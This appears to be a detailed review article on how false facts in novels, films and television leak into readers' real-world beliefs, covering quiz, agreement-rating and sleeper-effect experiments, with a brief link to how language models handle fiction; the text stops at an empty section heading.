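# How facts and falsehoods in fiction become real-world beliefs, and what this implies for judging language models

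## What does it mean for a claim to pass from fiction into belief?

People learn about the world from novels, films and television dramas, and some of what they learn is false. Psychologists have studied how this happens since at least the early 1990s, often with a simple procedure. For example, a student reads a short story in which a character mentions crossing the Atlantic, "the largest ocean in the world". A few minutes later, she takes a general-knowledge quiz and answers "the Atlantic" when asked to name the largest ocean. The correct answer is the Pacific. She knew the story was fiction, and she may have known the correct answer before she read it.

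The story gave her what psychologists call fictional information. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical paper on how memory handles invented material, defines it by two features. It originates in an act of imagining, and the person who remembers it takes it to be "decoupled" from the real world, meaning that nobody offers it for evaluation against that world. It would be misplaced, for example, to ask whether Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, has passed a government inspection. The definition also covers films, video games, children's pretend play, daydreams and the small pretences of ironic conversation. It does not require a plot, so an animal that someone invents is fictional information too.

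Lies and fake news are not fiction under this definition, because the people who produce them present them as true of the world and mean to deceive. Honest errors are not fiction either. A man who misremembers his geography and tells a friend that the Atlantic is the largest ocean has made an assertion, and the friend can properly correct him. Gander and colleagues count even science's idealised explanations as factual, since a physicist who imagines a surface without friction is still trying to explain how real objects move. Whether a statement is true does not determine whether it is fiction, since a novel can contain true sentences.

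How the person takes the material is what matters, and people can get that wrong. In 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, and according to Gander and colleagues, many listeners believed that Martians were invading. Those listeners had missed the fictional frame, which is whatever marks a text as not asserting its content, such as a genre label, an instruction to pretend, or a "suppose that" at the head of a sentence. Their mistake is easy to understand, since anyone who takes a play for a news bulletin will believe it as they would believe the news. The student with the ocean question is more puzzling, because she saw the frame and used the claim anyway.

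### Why the label on the cover does not settle the matter

Part of the explanation is that a text presented as fiction still mixes fact and invention. A novel may put a real president among invented ministers, in a city with real streets, under the ordinary law of gravity. Gander and colleagues therefore treat a fictional work as a hierarchy in which each element has its own status as real or invented, so an invented event can involve a real person with some real and some invented traits. Appel and Richter (2007) argue in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* that stories inevitably contain much information that applies to the real world, and that nobody has made a convincing case for a mental switch that keeps all of it out of readers' beliefs.

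So the reader has to judge each claim separately, often with little to go on. The author who wrote the remark about the Atlantic may have invented a world with different oceans, or may want us to notice that the character is ignorant. The remark may also be ordinary background, which novelists supply all the time and mostly get right. The reader can learn about the Earth from the remark only if it is background, and the sentence itself doesn't show whether it is. She could protect herself by believing nothing she reads in fiction, but then she would also learn nothing from a well-researched historical novel.

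In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) ran one of the first systematic studies of this question, using a story about a student named Brad who is kidnapped, apparently by a radical political group. Brad's captivity is a context-bound detail because it concerns only the story's own people, places and events. The characters also discuss health and other real-world topics, and one of them may remark that most forms of mental illness are contagious. This claim is context-free because, if true, it would also hold outside the story. Context-free claims raise the problem of belief more sharply, since a reader can forget Brad and still bring the remark about mental illness into her next conversation with a doctor.

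*Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world* (Salovich, Imundo and Rapp, 2022) separates context-free claims into simple facts and broader assertions. "Dried grapes are called prunes" gets a simple fact wrong, and because there is one right answer, researchers can test it with a quiz question after the story. "Toothbrushing causes gum disease" is a broader assertion. The weight of the evidence is against it, but brushing too hard can irritate the gums, so researchers can ask how far readers agree with it.

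### Leakage, and where the information goes

Leakage is using or accepting a claim about the real world because it appeared in fiction. The term applies equally to people and to language models, which are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from fiction, along with much else on the internet, and people ask them to work within stories and made-up premises. In *Taking the unreal seriously*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) urged developers of these models to consider how their training material presents fiction. Anyone who wants to call leakage in a model a defect has reason to ask how often it occurs in people.

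In people, leakage depends partly on how memory stores what they read. In incorporation, a reader stores the line about the Atlantic with everything else she knows about oceans, so any question about oceans can bring it to mind. In compartmentalisation, she stores it separately, tied to the story it came from. Gerrig and Prentice found signs of both. Fictional information affected their participants' judgements about the real world but kept some features of separate storage. They concluded that readers form "hybrid representations".

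Psychologists call the judgement of where a remembered piece of information came from source monitoring. Leakage can happen when this judgement fails, as when the student forgets that she got the Atlantic from a story and so treats it as something she knows. But it can also happen without such a failure, because a reader can remember exactly where she met a claim and still think it true, since stories do contain truths. There is also direct evidence that leakage is not simply a failure of source monitoring. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) read stories to children of early school age and found that only the older ones repeated the stories' errors in a later test, even though they were better at remembering where information had come from.

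### What the experiments measure

Researchers cannot observe a belief directly, so they infer it from what people do after reading, mostly from their answers on a test, their ratings of agreement, and the time they take to reject a claim.

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories and then, after a brief delay, general-knowledge questions, some of which the stories had touched on. A participant who gave a story's wrong answer did not necessarily believe it. She may have had no idea and given the only answer that came to mind. She may have thought the experimenter wanted answers from the stories. Or she may have known that the Pacific is larger than the Atlantic and still written down the first ocean she thought of. This last possibility is plausible because readers often fail to notice anything wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the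 largest ocean, and later show that they know it is the Pacific (Cantor and Marsh, 2017, *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*). Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that people repeated story errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. We cannot tell from a single quiz whether the story replaced what those people knew or they failed to use it.

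Ratings of agreement look closer to belief, since researchers ask people directly how far they accept a claim. Suppose that readers of a misleading story give "exercise weakens the heart" an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while other people give it 2.6. The story has had an effect, but 3.4 is still on the side of disagreement, and the average could hide either a large change in a few readers or a slight change in nearly everyone. Familiarity alone can also raise ratings, because people tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found this "illusory truth effect" even in people who demonstrably knew better. Appel and Richter tried to partly address these problems by asking participants to report separately how certain they were of each rating, reasoning that people tend to act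 on a belief only when they are sure of it.

Another measure is how quickly people respond. Gerrig and Prentice timed people as they judged whether claims were true in the real world, and the judgements took longer when the story had contained the false version. Timing can detect an influence that a quiz or a rating would miss, because a participant who hesitates and then correctly answers "false" has made no error. For the same reason, it is the weakest evidence of belief. The delay suggests that the story's claim interfered with the judgement, but the reader may have remembered the claim, considered it and rejected it.

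A student with a settled belief that the Atlantic is the largest ocean would give the same answer to a differently worded question, and give it again a month later. She would stick to it when a friend suggested the Pacific, and she would reason from it, expecting, for example, that the Atlantic holds more water than any other ocean. One wrong answer in a quiz doesn't show that she would do any of these things.

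Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, conclude from the experiments that readers form beliefs about the real world from stories they know to be fiction. They use this to argue against the theory that belief by its nature aims at truth. Their argument requires that readers actually believe the claims, and a defender of the theory could reply that many of the experiments show only which answer came to mind. Salovich and colleagues are more guarded, and write of what people "believe or at least report to be true". The definition of leakage doesn't require belief either, since using a claim is enough, whether or not the user would stand by it.

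### The basic measure

Even as a measure of use, the number of wrong answers is not informative on its own, because people make mistakes about oceans without any help from fiction. Researchers therefore need a second version of the story that leaves the matter out. In the misleading version the character wants to cross "the Atlantic, the largest ocean in the world", and in the neutral version he wants to cross "the largest ocean in the world", with no name attached. Leakage is then a difference between two rates:

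leakage = (rate of the story's wrong answer after the misleading version) − (rate of that same answer after the neutral version)

A hypothetical example shows why the subtraction is needed. Suppose 200 people are randomly split into two groups of 100, each group reads a different version, and the stories touch on two questions.

| Story's wrong answer | After misleading version | After neutral version | Leakage |
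|---|---|---|---|
| "Atlantic" (largest ocean) | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 25 percentage points |
| "Sydney" (capital of Australia) | 45 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 10 percentage points |

The story had a much larger effect on the ocean question than on the question about Australia's capital. The first column shows more errors on the capital, which nearly half the story's readers got wrong, but most of them would have got it wrong anyway because people often mistake Sydney for the capital. We can estimate the story's effect on the group, but not on each reader. Of the 30 people who wrote "Atlantic", about five would probably have done so without the story, and we can't tell from the data which ones.

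The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose a researcher compared against a version with the correct fact, in which the character wants to cross the Pacific, and only 1 reader in 100 answered "Atlantic". The difference would be 29 points instead of 25. The extra four points would come from the help the true claim gave readers, not from the false claim. The same applies to the other outcomes, where a researcher subtracts the average rating or response time of people who read a story without the claim.

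Counting the correct answers also helps show what the story replaced. Suppose that after the neutral version 70 people wrote "Pacific", 5 wrote "Atlantic" and 25 left a blank or named another ocean. After the misleading version, the figures were 60, 30 and 10. Leakage is 25 points, but correct answers fell by only 10. On balance, then, 10 of the 25 points came from people who would otherwise have answered correctly, and 15 from people who would have given no answer or a different wrong one.

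## Do readers repeat a story's false facts on a later knowledge test?

Readers often repeat a story's false facts on a later test. In one experiment, the average student read eight false facts in stories and gave about three of them as answers on the quizzes that followed. When the stories left the answers out, students gave the same wrong answers less than 5% of the time.

The method comes from the 2003 study by Marsh and colleagues, who ran three experiments with it. Houts, who rebuilt the experiment with shorter stories for the master's thesis *Facts from Fiction* (2021), credits them with starting this line of research. Most later studies keep their procedure and change one thing, such as who reads the stories or the questions on the quiz.

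### The stories and the quiz

The experimenter starts with general-knowledge questions of known difficulty. Marsh's questions derive from a list that Nelson and Narens published in 1980, with norms for how hard people find each question. Researchers can therefore choose some facts that most people know and others that few do.

A story then refers to each fact in a misleading, neutral or correct form. In a balanced design, the form varies across participants, and each form of a fact appears equally often. Otherwise, if only the hard facts happened to be misleading, a researcher could mistake ordinary ignorance for an effect of the story.

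Participants spend a few minutes on an unrelated task between the reading and the quiz. Marsh and colleagues used a visual-spatial task, and later researchers have had people put digits in order. The pause clears the story's last sentences from working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. The quiz then mixes questions about the planted facts with questions about facts the stories didn't mention, so a participant who reads "What is the world's largest ocean?" has less reason to connect it to the story.

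In the 2003 experiments, reading a piece of information in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer on a later test, whether it was true or false and whether the fact being tested was obscure or better known. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect.

Marsh and colleagues also tested people after a week. The stories then had their strongest effect on questions that participants had already answered in the first session. This makes the result harder to interpret, because someone who writes "Atlantic" on Monday and again the following Monday may be remembering her own earlier answer rather than the story. Outside the laboratory, people also rehearse what they read, for instance by retelling a plot to a friend, so the practice is not wholly artificial. But we can't infer from this result how long a reader would remember a single line in a novel if she never used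 it.

### How large the effect is

Researchers later adapted two of Marsh's stories, with 24 of the facts from the 2003 study, for an experiment with 72 undergraduates. Each student read both stories, one with a narrator who seemed reliable and one with a narrator who seemed unreliable, and took a quiz after each. Students were told to leave a question blank rather than guess. The figures here average over both narrators.

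| Form of the reference | Story's wrong answer | Correct answer | Blank or another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% | 42.3% |
| Neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% | 64.8% |
| Correct | 3.5% | 51.4% | 45.1% |

The first column gives the leakage:

leakage = 36.5 − 4.6 = 31.9 percentage points

The choice of comparison hardly matters here, since subtracting the rate after the correct reference would give 33.0 points instead.

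Correct answers fell by much less, from 30.6% to 21.2%, so a net 9.4 points of the 31.9-point increase replaced correct answers. The other 22.5 points came from students who would otherwise have left the question blank or made a different mistake, and blanks were much more common than other mistakes. The stories therefore mostly gave students a false answer where they would have had none. That can still do harm, because a student who leaves a blank knows that she doesn't know the answer and might look it up, but she has no reason to once the story has given her one.

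The stories also taught students true facts, at nearly the same rate as false ones when measured as a share of the possible gain. Correct references raised right answers from 30.6% to 51.4%, a gain of 20.8 points, while misleading references raised the matching wrong answers by 31.9 points. Comparing these gains directly would be unfair because nearly a third of the answers were already right without a reference, which left less room for improvement. Correct references could have added at most 69.4 points, so they achieved 30% of the possible gain. Misleading references could have added at most 95.4 points, so they achieved 33%.

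If that is right, the students did very little to screen out false facts, and a story's effect on their knowledge depended mostly on how much of it was accurate. Teachers who assign novels or show films in class are relying on students to learn the accurate facts. In *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom*, Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012) reviewed laboratory experiments and classroom demonstrations and found that fiction does help students learn accurate information. They also warned that fictional sources often contain errors, which students can learn too.

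The basic result has held up well. About a dozen publications reported some form of it between 2003 and 2014, although most came from two research groups. The researchers who tested the 72 students ran a second experiment with 52 others and a new story. These students gave the story's wrong answer to 46.4% of the questions after a misleading reference, compared with 2.2% after a correct one. The researchers had dropped the neutral form, so leakage in the strict sense is unknown. Houts, at the University of Arkansas, also found that false statements in stories lowered accuracy on the quiz. Readers were more likely to repeat a subtle error, such as calling Saturn the largest planet, than a glaring one, such as calling Pluto the largest.

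Many participants in these studies are university students who read a story or two for course credit. The facts are pub-quiz trivia that few people care much about, such as whether the Atlantic is larger than the Pacific. Readers might be more careful with a claim about a drug they take, but we can't determine that from these experiments.

### When readers already know the right answer

The figures so far don't show who repeats the errors. It may be only the people who never knew the right answer and reasonably accepted the story's. To find out, *Creating illusions of knowledge* asked participants its general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read any stories. A participant might correctly name Edison as the inventor of the light bulb, then read a story that credits Franklin, and then take the quiz again.

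The effect was as large for facts that people had known as for facts they had not. Many people would expect the early quiz to protect a reader who knew the right answer, because she had recently recalled it, which is usually good practice.

The results from the 72 students also suggest that knowledge is not a strong defence, though nobody had tested those students beforehand. After a neutral reference, 30.6% of their answers were correct and 64.8% were blanks or other mistakes. The misleading reference reduced correct answers by 9.4 points, or 31%, and blanks and other mistakes by 22.5 points, or 35%. If knowledge were a strong defence, correct answers should have fallen by a much smaller percentage than blanks and other mistakes. The estimate is rough, because it treats the net change in each category as if all the movement had gone one way.

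The quiz does not establish that participants believed the false information. A participant who wrote "Edison" in the first session and "Franklin" in the last may still have both names in memory. If so, she might well answer "Edison" again a few months later, or as soon as somebody asked whether she was sure. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026), a study of how readers judge claims about contested scientific issues, therefore makes a stronger claim than the quiz supports when it says that participants in the experiment considered the false information true.

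Either way, the finding shows that leakage also affects well-informed readers. They start with more correct answers than uninformed readers and still have more after reading a story, but they seem to lose correct answers at about the same rate as uninformed readers pick up errors.

### Facts the story never states

The stories discussed so far all stated their errors explicitly. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) asked whether readers also pick up false facts that a story only implies. Their stories contained correct, neutral or misleading references to the real world, which readers could combine with another reference in a later sentence to draw a conclusion.

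In an invented example, a character early in a story mentions "Saturn, the largest planet in the solar system", and someone later remarks that the Great Red Spot is a storm on the largest planet. A reader who combines these remarks will conclude that the Great Red Spot is on Saturn. The story never says so, and it is false, because the storm is on Jupiter. The quiz then includes the question "Which planet has the Great Red Spot?"

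Butler and colleagues found that participants drew such conclusions and retained them until the test. It made no difference whether the conclusions were true or false. The distance between the two sentences in the text also made no difference, which suggests that readers were connecting what they read and not just responding to two words that appeared together.

The reader in the example reasons correctly from a true remark about the Great Red Spot, and the error comes entirely from the earlier mention of Saturn. A single false premise can therefore produce several false answers, depending on what else is in the story, and a quiz that covers only the stated facts will miss them. An editor checking the manuscript sentence by sentence would find the mistake about Saturn but not the one about the storm, because no sentence states it. Something similar happened in an experiment with plain statements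 instead of stories, where seeing certain premises affected how true new statements that followed from them seemed to people.

### Older readers and people with Alzheimer's disease

Ageing could make readers repeat more of a story's errors or fewer. Older people tend to have more trouble remembering where they learned something, so they might more often mistake a story's errors for things they know. But they also tend to remember less of what they have just read, so they might have fewer errors to repeat.

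In 2005 Marsh and colleagues compared healthy younger adults, healthy older adults, and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. Everyone listened to and read stories that contained correct and incorrect facts, and later took a general-knowledge test. The healthy older adults repeated the stories' errors, but less than the younger adults did. The stories had a reduced effect on the people with dementia, and this effect was strongest when the situation reminded them that the answers might be in the stories.

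True facts followed a different pattern. Correct references to fairly well-known facts helped all the groups to answer correctly, including the people with dementia.

Marsh and colleagues explain the difference with two kinds of memory. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as knowing what an ocean is, and episodic memory is memory for particular experiences, such as reading a certain story this morning. Someone who has known for decades that the Pacific is the largest ocean may only need a reminder, and a story can provide one even if she soon forgets reading it. But she has no earlier knowledge that would lead her to answer "the Atlantic", so to give that answer she has to retain something from the story, which Alzheimer's disease makes difficult.

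On this account, leakage is partly a result of having a good memory. Older children repeat more story errors than younger ones, which fits this account. But it fits poorly with the view that readers simply add a story's errors to their general knowledge. Butler and colleagues write that readers integrate their inferences into their "knowledge bases". If a reader needs her memory of the story to produce the error, the error may still be stored with the story, at least on the day she reads it. The 2005 results don't rule out the possibility that, over time, readers forget the story but remember the claim.

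Given these results, a story may improve readers' scores on well-known facts more by reminding them of the facts than by teaching them. Reminding cannot explain all of the gain, because the 2003 experiments also found a gain for obscure facts, which few of those readers can have known already.

### Do readers believe the answer or only repeat it?

All of these results could occur without a story changing anyone's mind. The student might write "Atlantic" only because she saw the word recently, as she might if she had seen it on a poster.

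Participants' reports about their own answers give the sceptic some support. In the 2003 study, people were aware that they were using the stories, so they could have been treating the quiz as a test of what they had just read.

But the same people also tended to say that they had known the answers before the experiment. Reading an answer in a story made them more likely to say this, even for wrong answers that people rarely give unless they have read the story. A reader can consistently say that the story mentioned an answer and that she already knew it. For most of the wrong answers, though, her claim that she already knew it has to be mistaken. Among the 72 students, wrong answers were about eight times as common after a misleading reference as after a neutral one, so students would not have given roughly seven in eight of them without the misleading reference.

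This suggests that a student is doing more than repeating a phrase, since she could do that without claiming she knew the answer all along. She seems to regard the answer as part of her own knowledge, which is much closer to believing it. The evidence is not conclusive, because she may be inferring that she has known the answer for years from how easily it came to mind.

The students may also have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. However, the instructions invited the 72 students to leave answers blank, and they could do so without penalty. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) also found that warning students about errors in the stories did not reduce their reliance on them, whereas students trying to please the experimenter would presumably have heeded the warning. In other research, readers who were given the option of withholding judgement made fewer wrong judgements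 but also fewer right ones. If they had privately recognised the false claims as merely part of a story, they could have withheld judgement on only those.

The conclusions that Butler and colleagues studied are also hard for the sceptic to explain, because the story never states them in a sentence that the reader could repeat. In the planet example, the word "Saturn" may be fresh in her mind, but she has to connect it with the storm herself. She may still not have accepted the conclusion about the real solar system. Readers often work things out about invented worlds, so she could have worked out where the storm is in the story and then given that answer on the quiz because she had no better one.

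A true-or-false test can also show whether readers accept a story's false facts. Researchers had 105 students read a story on a screen and then judge statements such as "The world's largest ocean is the Atlantic" as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Because each statement supplied the answer, the students didn't have to recall it and only had to decide whether it was right. They accepted more than half of the false statements that the story had contained, compared with 42% of the false statements that were new to them. The comparison is inexact because the new statements concerned different facts, and familiarity from any source can make a sentence seem truer. Still, a student who presses "true" has endorsed the claim, at least briefly. The story made no visible difference to how often students accepted true statements, but there was little room for improvement, since they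 accepted 89% of those it had contained and 88% of the others.

The simple objection, that students merely repeat a word they read recently, therefore looks wrong. But these experiments don't show whether the students held a settled belief, because none made them act on their answers or defend them against someone who disagreed. It would help to know whether people draw on fiction outside a quiz, and Marsh's recent work studies something similar. Duke University's *Elizabeth J. Marsh* page lists a May 2026 article on mental simulation, which means imagining events that one is not experiencing. The article reports that people use their memories of fiction for this when they lack experience of their own. For instance, someone who has never been inside a courtroom might draw on a film to picture her first day of jury service.

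## Do readers come to agree with false claims made by characters, and does it last?

When a character in a story contradicts something true, readers tend to agree with the truth slightly less, by about half a point on a nine-point scale. Researchers can still measure the difference two weeks later. The evidence that some effect lasts is much stronger than the evidence for some psychologists' claim that it grows with time.

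### The kidnapping story

Much of this research relies on versions of a story that Gerrig and Prentice used in 1991. In it, a student named Brad is kidnapped, but the kidnapping turns out to be a hoax staged by his parents and friends with the help of an actor. The characters discuss 16 topics that have little to do with the plot, such as whether seat belts help in a crash and whether a university degree improves the chance of getting a job. They make true claims about half of the topics and false claims about the other half.

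In the version that Appel and Richter used, the text has two forms, and each topic that gets a true claim in one form gets a false claim in the other. For example, some participants read that chocolate makes people gain weight, while others read that it makes them lose weight. Other participants read an unrelated story. Everyone then rates their agreement with statements on the 16 topics, mixed with statements on topics that the story never raised.

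Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) used this method to find out whether readers are more careful when they know the setting. They tested 29 students at Yale and 30 at Princeton, with about ten per story. Some students read a story set at their own university, and others read one set at the other university. Students agreed more with the false claims only when the story was set at the other university.

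The idea was that a familiar setting would seem more relevant to readers, who would then examine the claims more closely. This is possible, but knowing the Princeton campus doesn't help anyone judge whether mental illness is contagious, so any protection would have to come from readers paying closer attention and using what they already knew about medicine.

In *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999), Wheeler, Green and Brock reported three exact replications of the experiments. Students consistently moved towards the characters' claims, including blatantly false ones, but the researchers did not find that the setting made a difference.

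The small groups in the 1997 experiment help explain why one result held up and the other didn't. Suppose ten people read the story and ten read something else, and their average ratings vary as much as those of Appel and Richter's readers. The difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about two-thirds of a point. Even if the story moved all its readers by half a point, a researcher might see a shift of nearly a full point in one group of ten and almost none in another. She could then conclude that the setting had protected the second group, when the difference was due to chance.

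The same uncertainty applies to the persuasion itself, for which the 1997 experiment alone would be weak evidence. The replications make that evidence much stronger. They also make it unlikely that setting has a large effect. A small effect could easily be missed, because showing that persuasion differs between two settings takes many more participants than showing that it occurs.

The replications establish the effect for this story, but not for fiction in general. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, researchers showed people in Britain and Belgium an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government cover-ups and the paranormal. The episode strongly promoted a conspiracy theory, but viewers did not become more likely to endorse conspiracy beliefs that matched it. Perhaps many viewers already had firm views on such theories, whereas few readers of the kidnapping story had probably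 thought much about, for example, whether tears contain more toxic substances than water.

### How far agreement falls

Appel and Richter translated the story into German and moved it to Heidelberg, a university city. They added a love story because some early readers had found the text unlike literature. Of their 81 participants, 58 read the 19-page story and 23 read an equally long novel excerpt that contained nothing relevant to the ratings. Half of the participants rated the statements straight after reading, and the other half about two weeks later.

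The table shows how the story's readers differed from the control group. A negative number in the first two rows means that the readers agreed less with the truth.

| Difference from control readers | Straight after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth, after a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Agreement with the truth, after a true claim | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Certainty about the rating, after a false claim | −0.21 | −0.05 |
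| Certainty about the rating, after a true claim | +0.38 | +0.12 |

True claims had no reliable effect on agreement, whereas in the quiz experiments readers learned true facts from stories about as well as false ones. This is probably because most people already accept true claims such as "seat belts help in a crash", so reading a character say so can't raise their agreement much.

Averaged over both delays, false claims reduced agreement with the truth by 0.49 points on a nine-point scale, or about 6% of the distance between its ends. The average would change by this much if about half the readers moved one point and the rest did not move.

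Appel and Richter call the persuasive effects large, and statistically they are. Their readers' average scores typically differed from one another by only about 0.7 points, so a shift of half a point is large by comparison. But an effect can be large by this standard and still leave nearly everyone with roughly the opinion they started with.

Readers who agree less strongly with a true claim may still agree with it. Appel and Richter reported how readers' ratings differed from the control group's, but not the ratings themselves, so we can't tell whether readers ended up on the wrong side of the scale on any topic.

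This is more likely on some topics than others. The 16 topics also included whether kidnappings had recently become more common, and many people probably have no firm opinion on that. A reader who starts near the middle of the scale has to shift only slightly to cross the midpoint. The shift may also be reasonable, since a novelist who writes about kidnapping might well have looked up the figures.

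Appel and Richter found no relationship between how much readers enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and how far their beliefs shifted after reading false claims. After reading true claims, people who scored higher on this trait agreed more with the truth. With only 58 readers, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

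The small control group weakens these figures. Appel and Richter subtracted its average as if it were exact, but it came from only 23 people, and another 23 would have given a somewhat different average. Comparing false claims with true ones largely avoids this problem, because every topic appeared in both forms. In that comparison, the immediate effect is only just statistically significant, as a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The effect after two weeks is much clearer.

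### The sleeper effect

Psychologists expect most persuasion to fade, but Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found an exception in the 1940s. They measured the opinions of American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after the soldiers had seen an army film. Viewers' opinions differed more from those of other soldiers after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this delayed increase a sleeper effect.

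The usual explanation is that people remember a claim but forget their reason for doubting it, such as an unreliable source. Suppose a woman hears a rumour about a local restaurant from the owner of a rival one. She dismisses it at first because of its source, but a month later she remembers only the rumour and decides to eat elsewhere. Appel and Richter propose that fiction can work the same way. In their account, a reader who finds the claim that exercise weakens the heart in a story discounts it at first because the story is fiction, but later remembers the claim and forgets where it came from.

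*Our House of Cards* (Morris and Evans, 2014) reports that reviews of the wider research suggest a sleeper effect occurs when the message is persuasive by itself, the reason for doubt is strong enough to hold it back at first, and people lose that reason faster than they lose the message. Attempts to produce the effect had failed almost as often as they had succeeded, so many researchers doubted that it existed.

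Appel and Richter also tested two views of how fiction persuades. According to general theories of persuasion, a changed opinion lasts only if people have thought the arguments through. Readers seldom do this with a passing remark in a novel, so the effect should fade. Theories specific to stories predict a lasting or growing effect, because a reader absorbed in a story remembers it vividly but pays little attention to where the information in it came from. The rise from 0.34 to 0.61 seems to favour the theories specific to stories.

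However, the statistical support for that rise is weak. Appel and Richter tested the gap between false and true claims, which grew from 0.34 points to 0.76. The increase was statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one so large about 3% of the time. But about a third of it came from true claims, which readers endorsed slightly more after two weeks. The effect of the false claims grew by only 0.27 points. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 0.37, so the true change could be anything from a small decline to an increase of more than half a point.

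Different people also gave the ratings at each delay, so the experiment couldn't show whether any individual reader became more convinced. This design kept people from repeating their own earlier answers, which complicated the quiz experiments. However, chance differences between two groups of 29 readers can look like a change over time.

Even if the growth is real, forgetting the source may not explain it. Appel and Richter did not test whether their readers remembered where they had read the claims. They relied partly on the 2003 experiments by Marsh and colleagues, in which people could usually trace information to the stories soon after reading but were less accurate a week later. Those results make forgetting plausible, but they don't show that the readers who forgot were the ones whose beliefs changed.

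It is also unclear how much the fictional frame initially kept readers from accepting the claims. Readers had already moved by a third of a point right after reading, so the frame can't have blocked the claims completely. It may have weakened their effect, and an experimenter could check this by giving other people the same claims in a text presented as fact. If those people moved further at first, the frame would have held the story's readers back to some extent. Appel and Richter suggest another test, which is to remind readers of the story just before they rate the statements two weeks later. If the effect grew because readers had forgotten the source, the reminder should shrink it again.

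### Whether readers become surer

Appel and Richter expected readers to be less certain right after reading a false claim, when it was still new to them, and then to regain their certainty as the claim became part of their general knowledge. The averages in the table follow this pattern, which Appel and Richter took as evidence that readers had incorporated the claims.

The numbers are too uncertain to support this conclusion. The initial fall in certainty after false claims was 0.21 points, only slightly more than its standard error of 0.18. The overall pattern did not change significantly between the two delays either, and chance alone would produce a change at least as large about a third of the time. *Stories in Action*, a review of how stories affect people, nevertheless reports that readers held the changed beliefs with greater certainty after two weeks.

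A return to normal certainty, with the story's readers about as sure of their ratings as people who had never read it, would also be hard to interpret. A reader might be sure again because she has made the claim part of her general knowledge, or because she has forgotten the remark about exercise and no longer has anything to be unsure about. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which readers had changed their ratings and whether those same readers regained their certainty.

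### Attempts to find the effect again

The result most like Appel and Richter's comes from an experiment with a television drama. Pacific Standard's *Misinformation in TV Drama Can Gain Credibility* describes how Jakob Jensen of the University of Utah and colleagues showed 147 students an episode of the legal drama *Boston Legal*. In the episode, according to the Boston Globe's *TV's Sleeper Effect* (2011), a child has a severe allergic reaction at school, a teacher uses an EpiPen, and the child dies within seconds. The EpiPen, which injects adrenaline, is in fact a dependable treatment. Students questioned two weeks later had more doubts about the device than students questioned straight away.

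This second case is useful because it involves a different medium and a false claim that could affect how someone acts in an emergency. But it concerns only one claim, and the growth may be unrelated to forgetting that the episode was fiction. The characters argue both for and against EpiPens, and viewers might forget the arguments for them sooner than they forget a child's death. A student could then become more doubtful about EpiPens while still remembering that her doubts came from *Boston Legal*.

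Morris and Evans report that Jensen and colleagues wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to settle whether the delayed effect was real. Jensen and colleagues found no significant relationship between accepting the claim and transportation, the absorption in a story that Appel and Richter's explanation depends on. Students who identified with a character were more likely to accept the claim.

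Morris and Evans then ran their own test with 87 students at two American universities. Some watched the first episode of *House of Cards*, a drama about a ruthless congressman, and the rest watched the comedy *The Office*. As before, different people answered at each delay. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with general opinions about politics, rather than with false claims like the one about exercise.

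| Average agreement | *The Office* | *House of Cards*, straight after | *House of Cards*, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics is too complicated for me to understand | 3.38 | 4.29 | 5.07 |
| Effective politicians must be ruthless | 2.90 | 4.59 | 3.90 |
| Effective politicians must be manipulative | 2.75 | 4.68 | 3.47 |
| Effective politicians must spend a lot of time scheming | 2.90 | 4.26 | 3.53 |

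Only the belief that politics is too complicated was stronger after two weeks, and Morris and Evans offer a good explanation that doesn't involve the programme. The United States government shut down on 1 October 2013, and the students in the delayed group answered about one to two weeks into the shutdown, so the news may have made them find politics more confusing. The students who watched *The Office* can't help rule this out, because they had all answered by the day the shutdown began.

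The three beliefs about politicians weakened instead. Morris and Evans say that these beliefs returned to the level of the control group, but the averages were still 0.6 to 1 point higher. With about 30 people in one group and 21 in the other, differences of this size could be due to chance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the effect had disappeared or only shrunk. The episode's main message is that politicians are ruthless schemers, so a sleeper effect should have strengthened these beliefs.

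An older experiment, with nearly twice as many participants as Appel and Richter's, also did not find that the effect grew over time. In a thesis, *The Influence of Fictional Narratives on Beliefs about the World*, Thompson (2000) had 81 younger and 74 older adults read a story whose characters discussed 16 topics, half of them falsely. The story influenced readers' opinions, and how long they waited before answering made no significant difference. This is consistent with an effect that lasts for a while without growing, although the experiment could have missed a modest change in either direction.

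Unlike Appel and Richter, Thompson also tested whether people remembered where the information came from. Thompson expected older adults to have worse memory for sources, and so predicted that they would be more susceptible if stories persuade because readers forget the source. Age made no difference to persuasion, and Thompson concluded that confusion about sources was not the cause. But the older adults remembered the sources about as well as the younger ones, so the two groups should have been equally susceptible even if forgetting the source were the whole explanation. Comparing them therefore can't show whether forgetting plays a part.

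## Which claims leave the story and which stay inside it?

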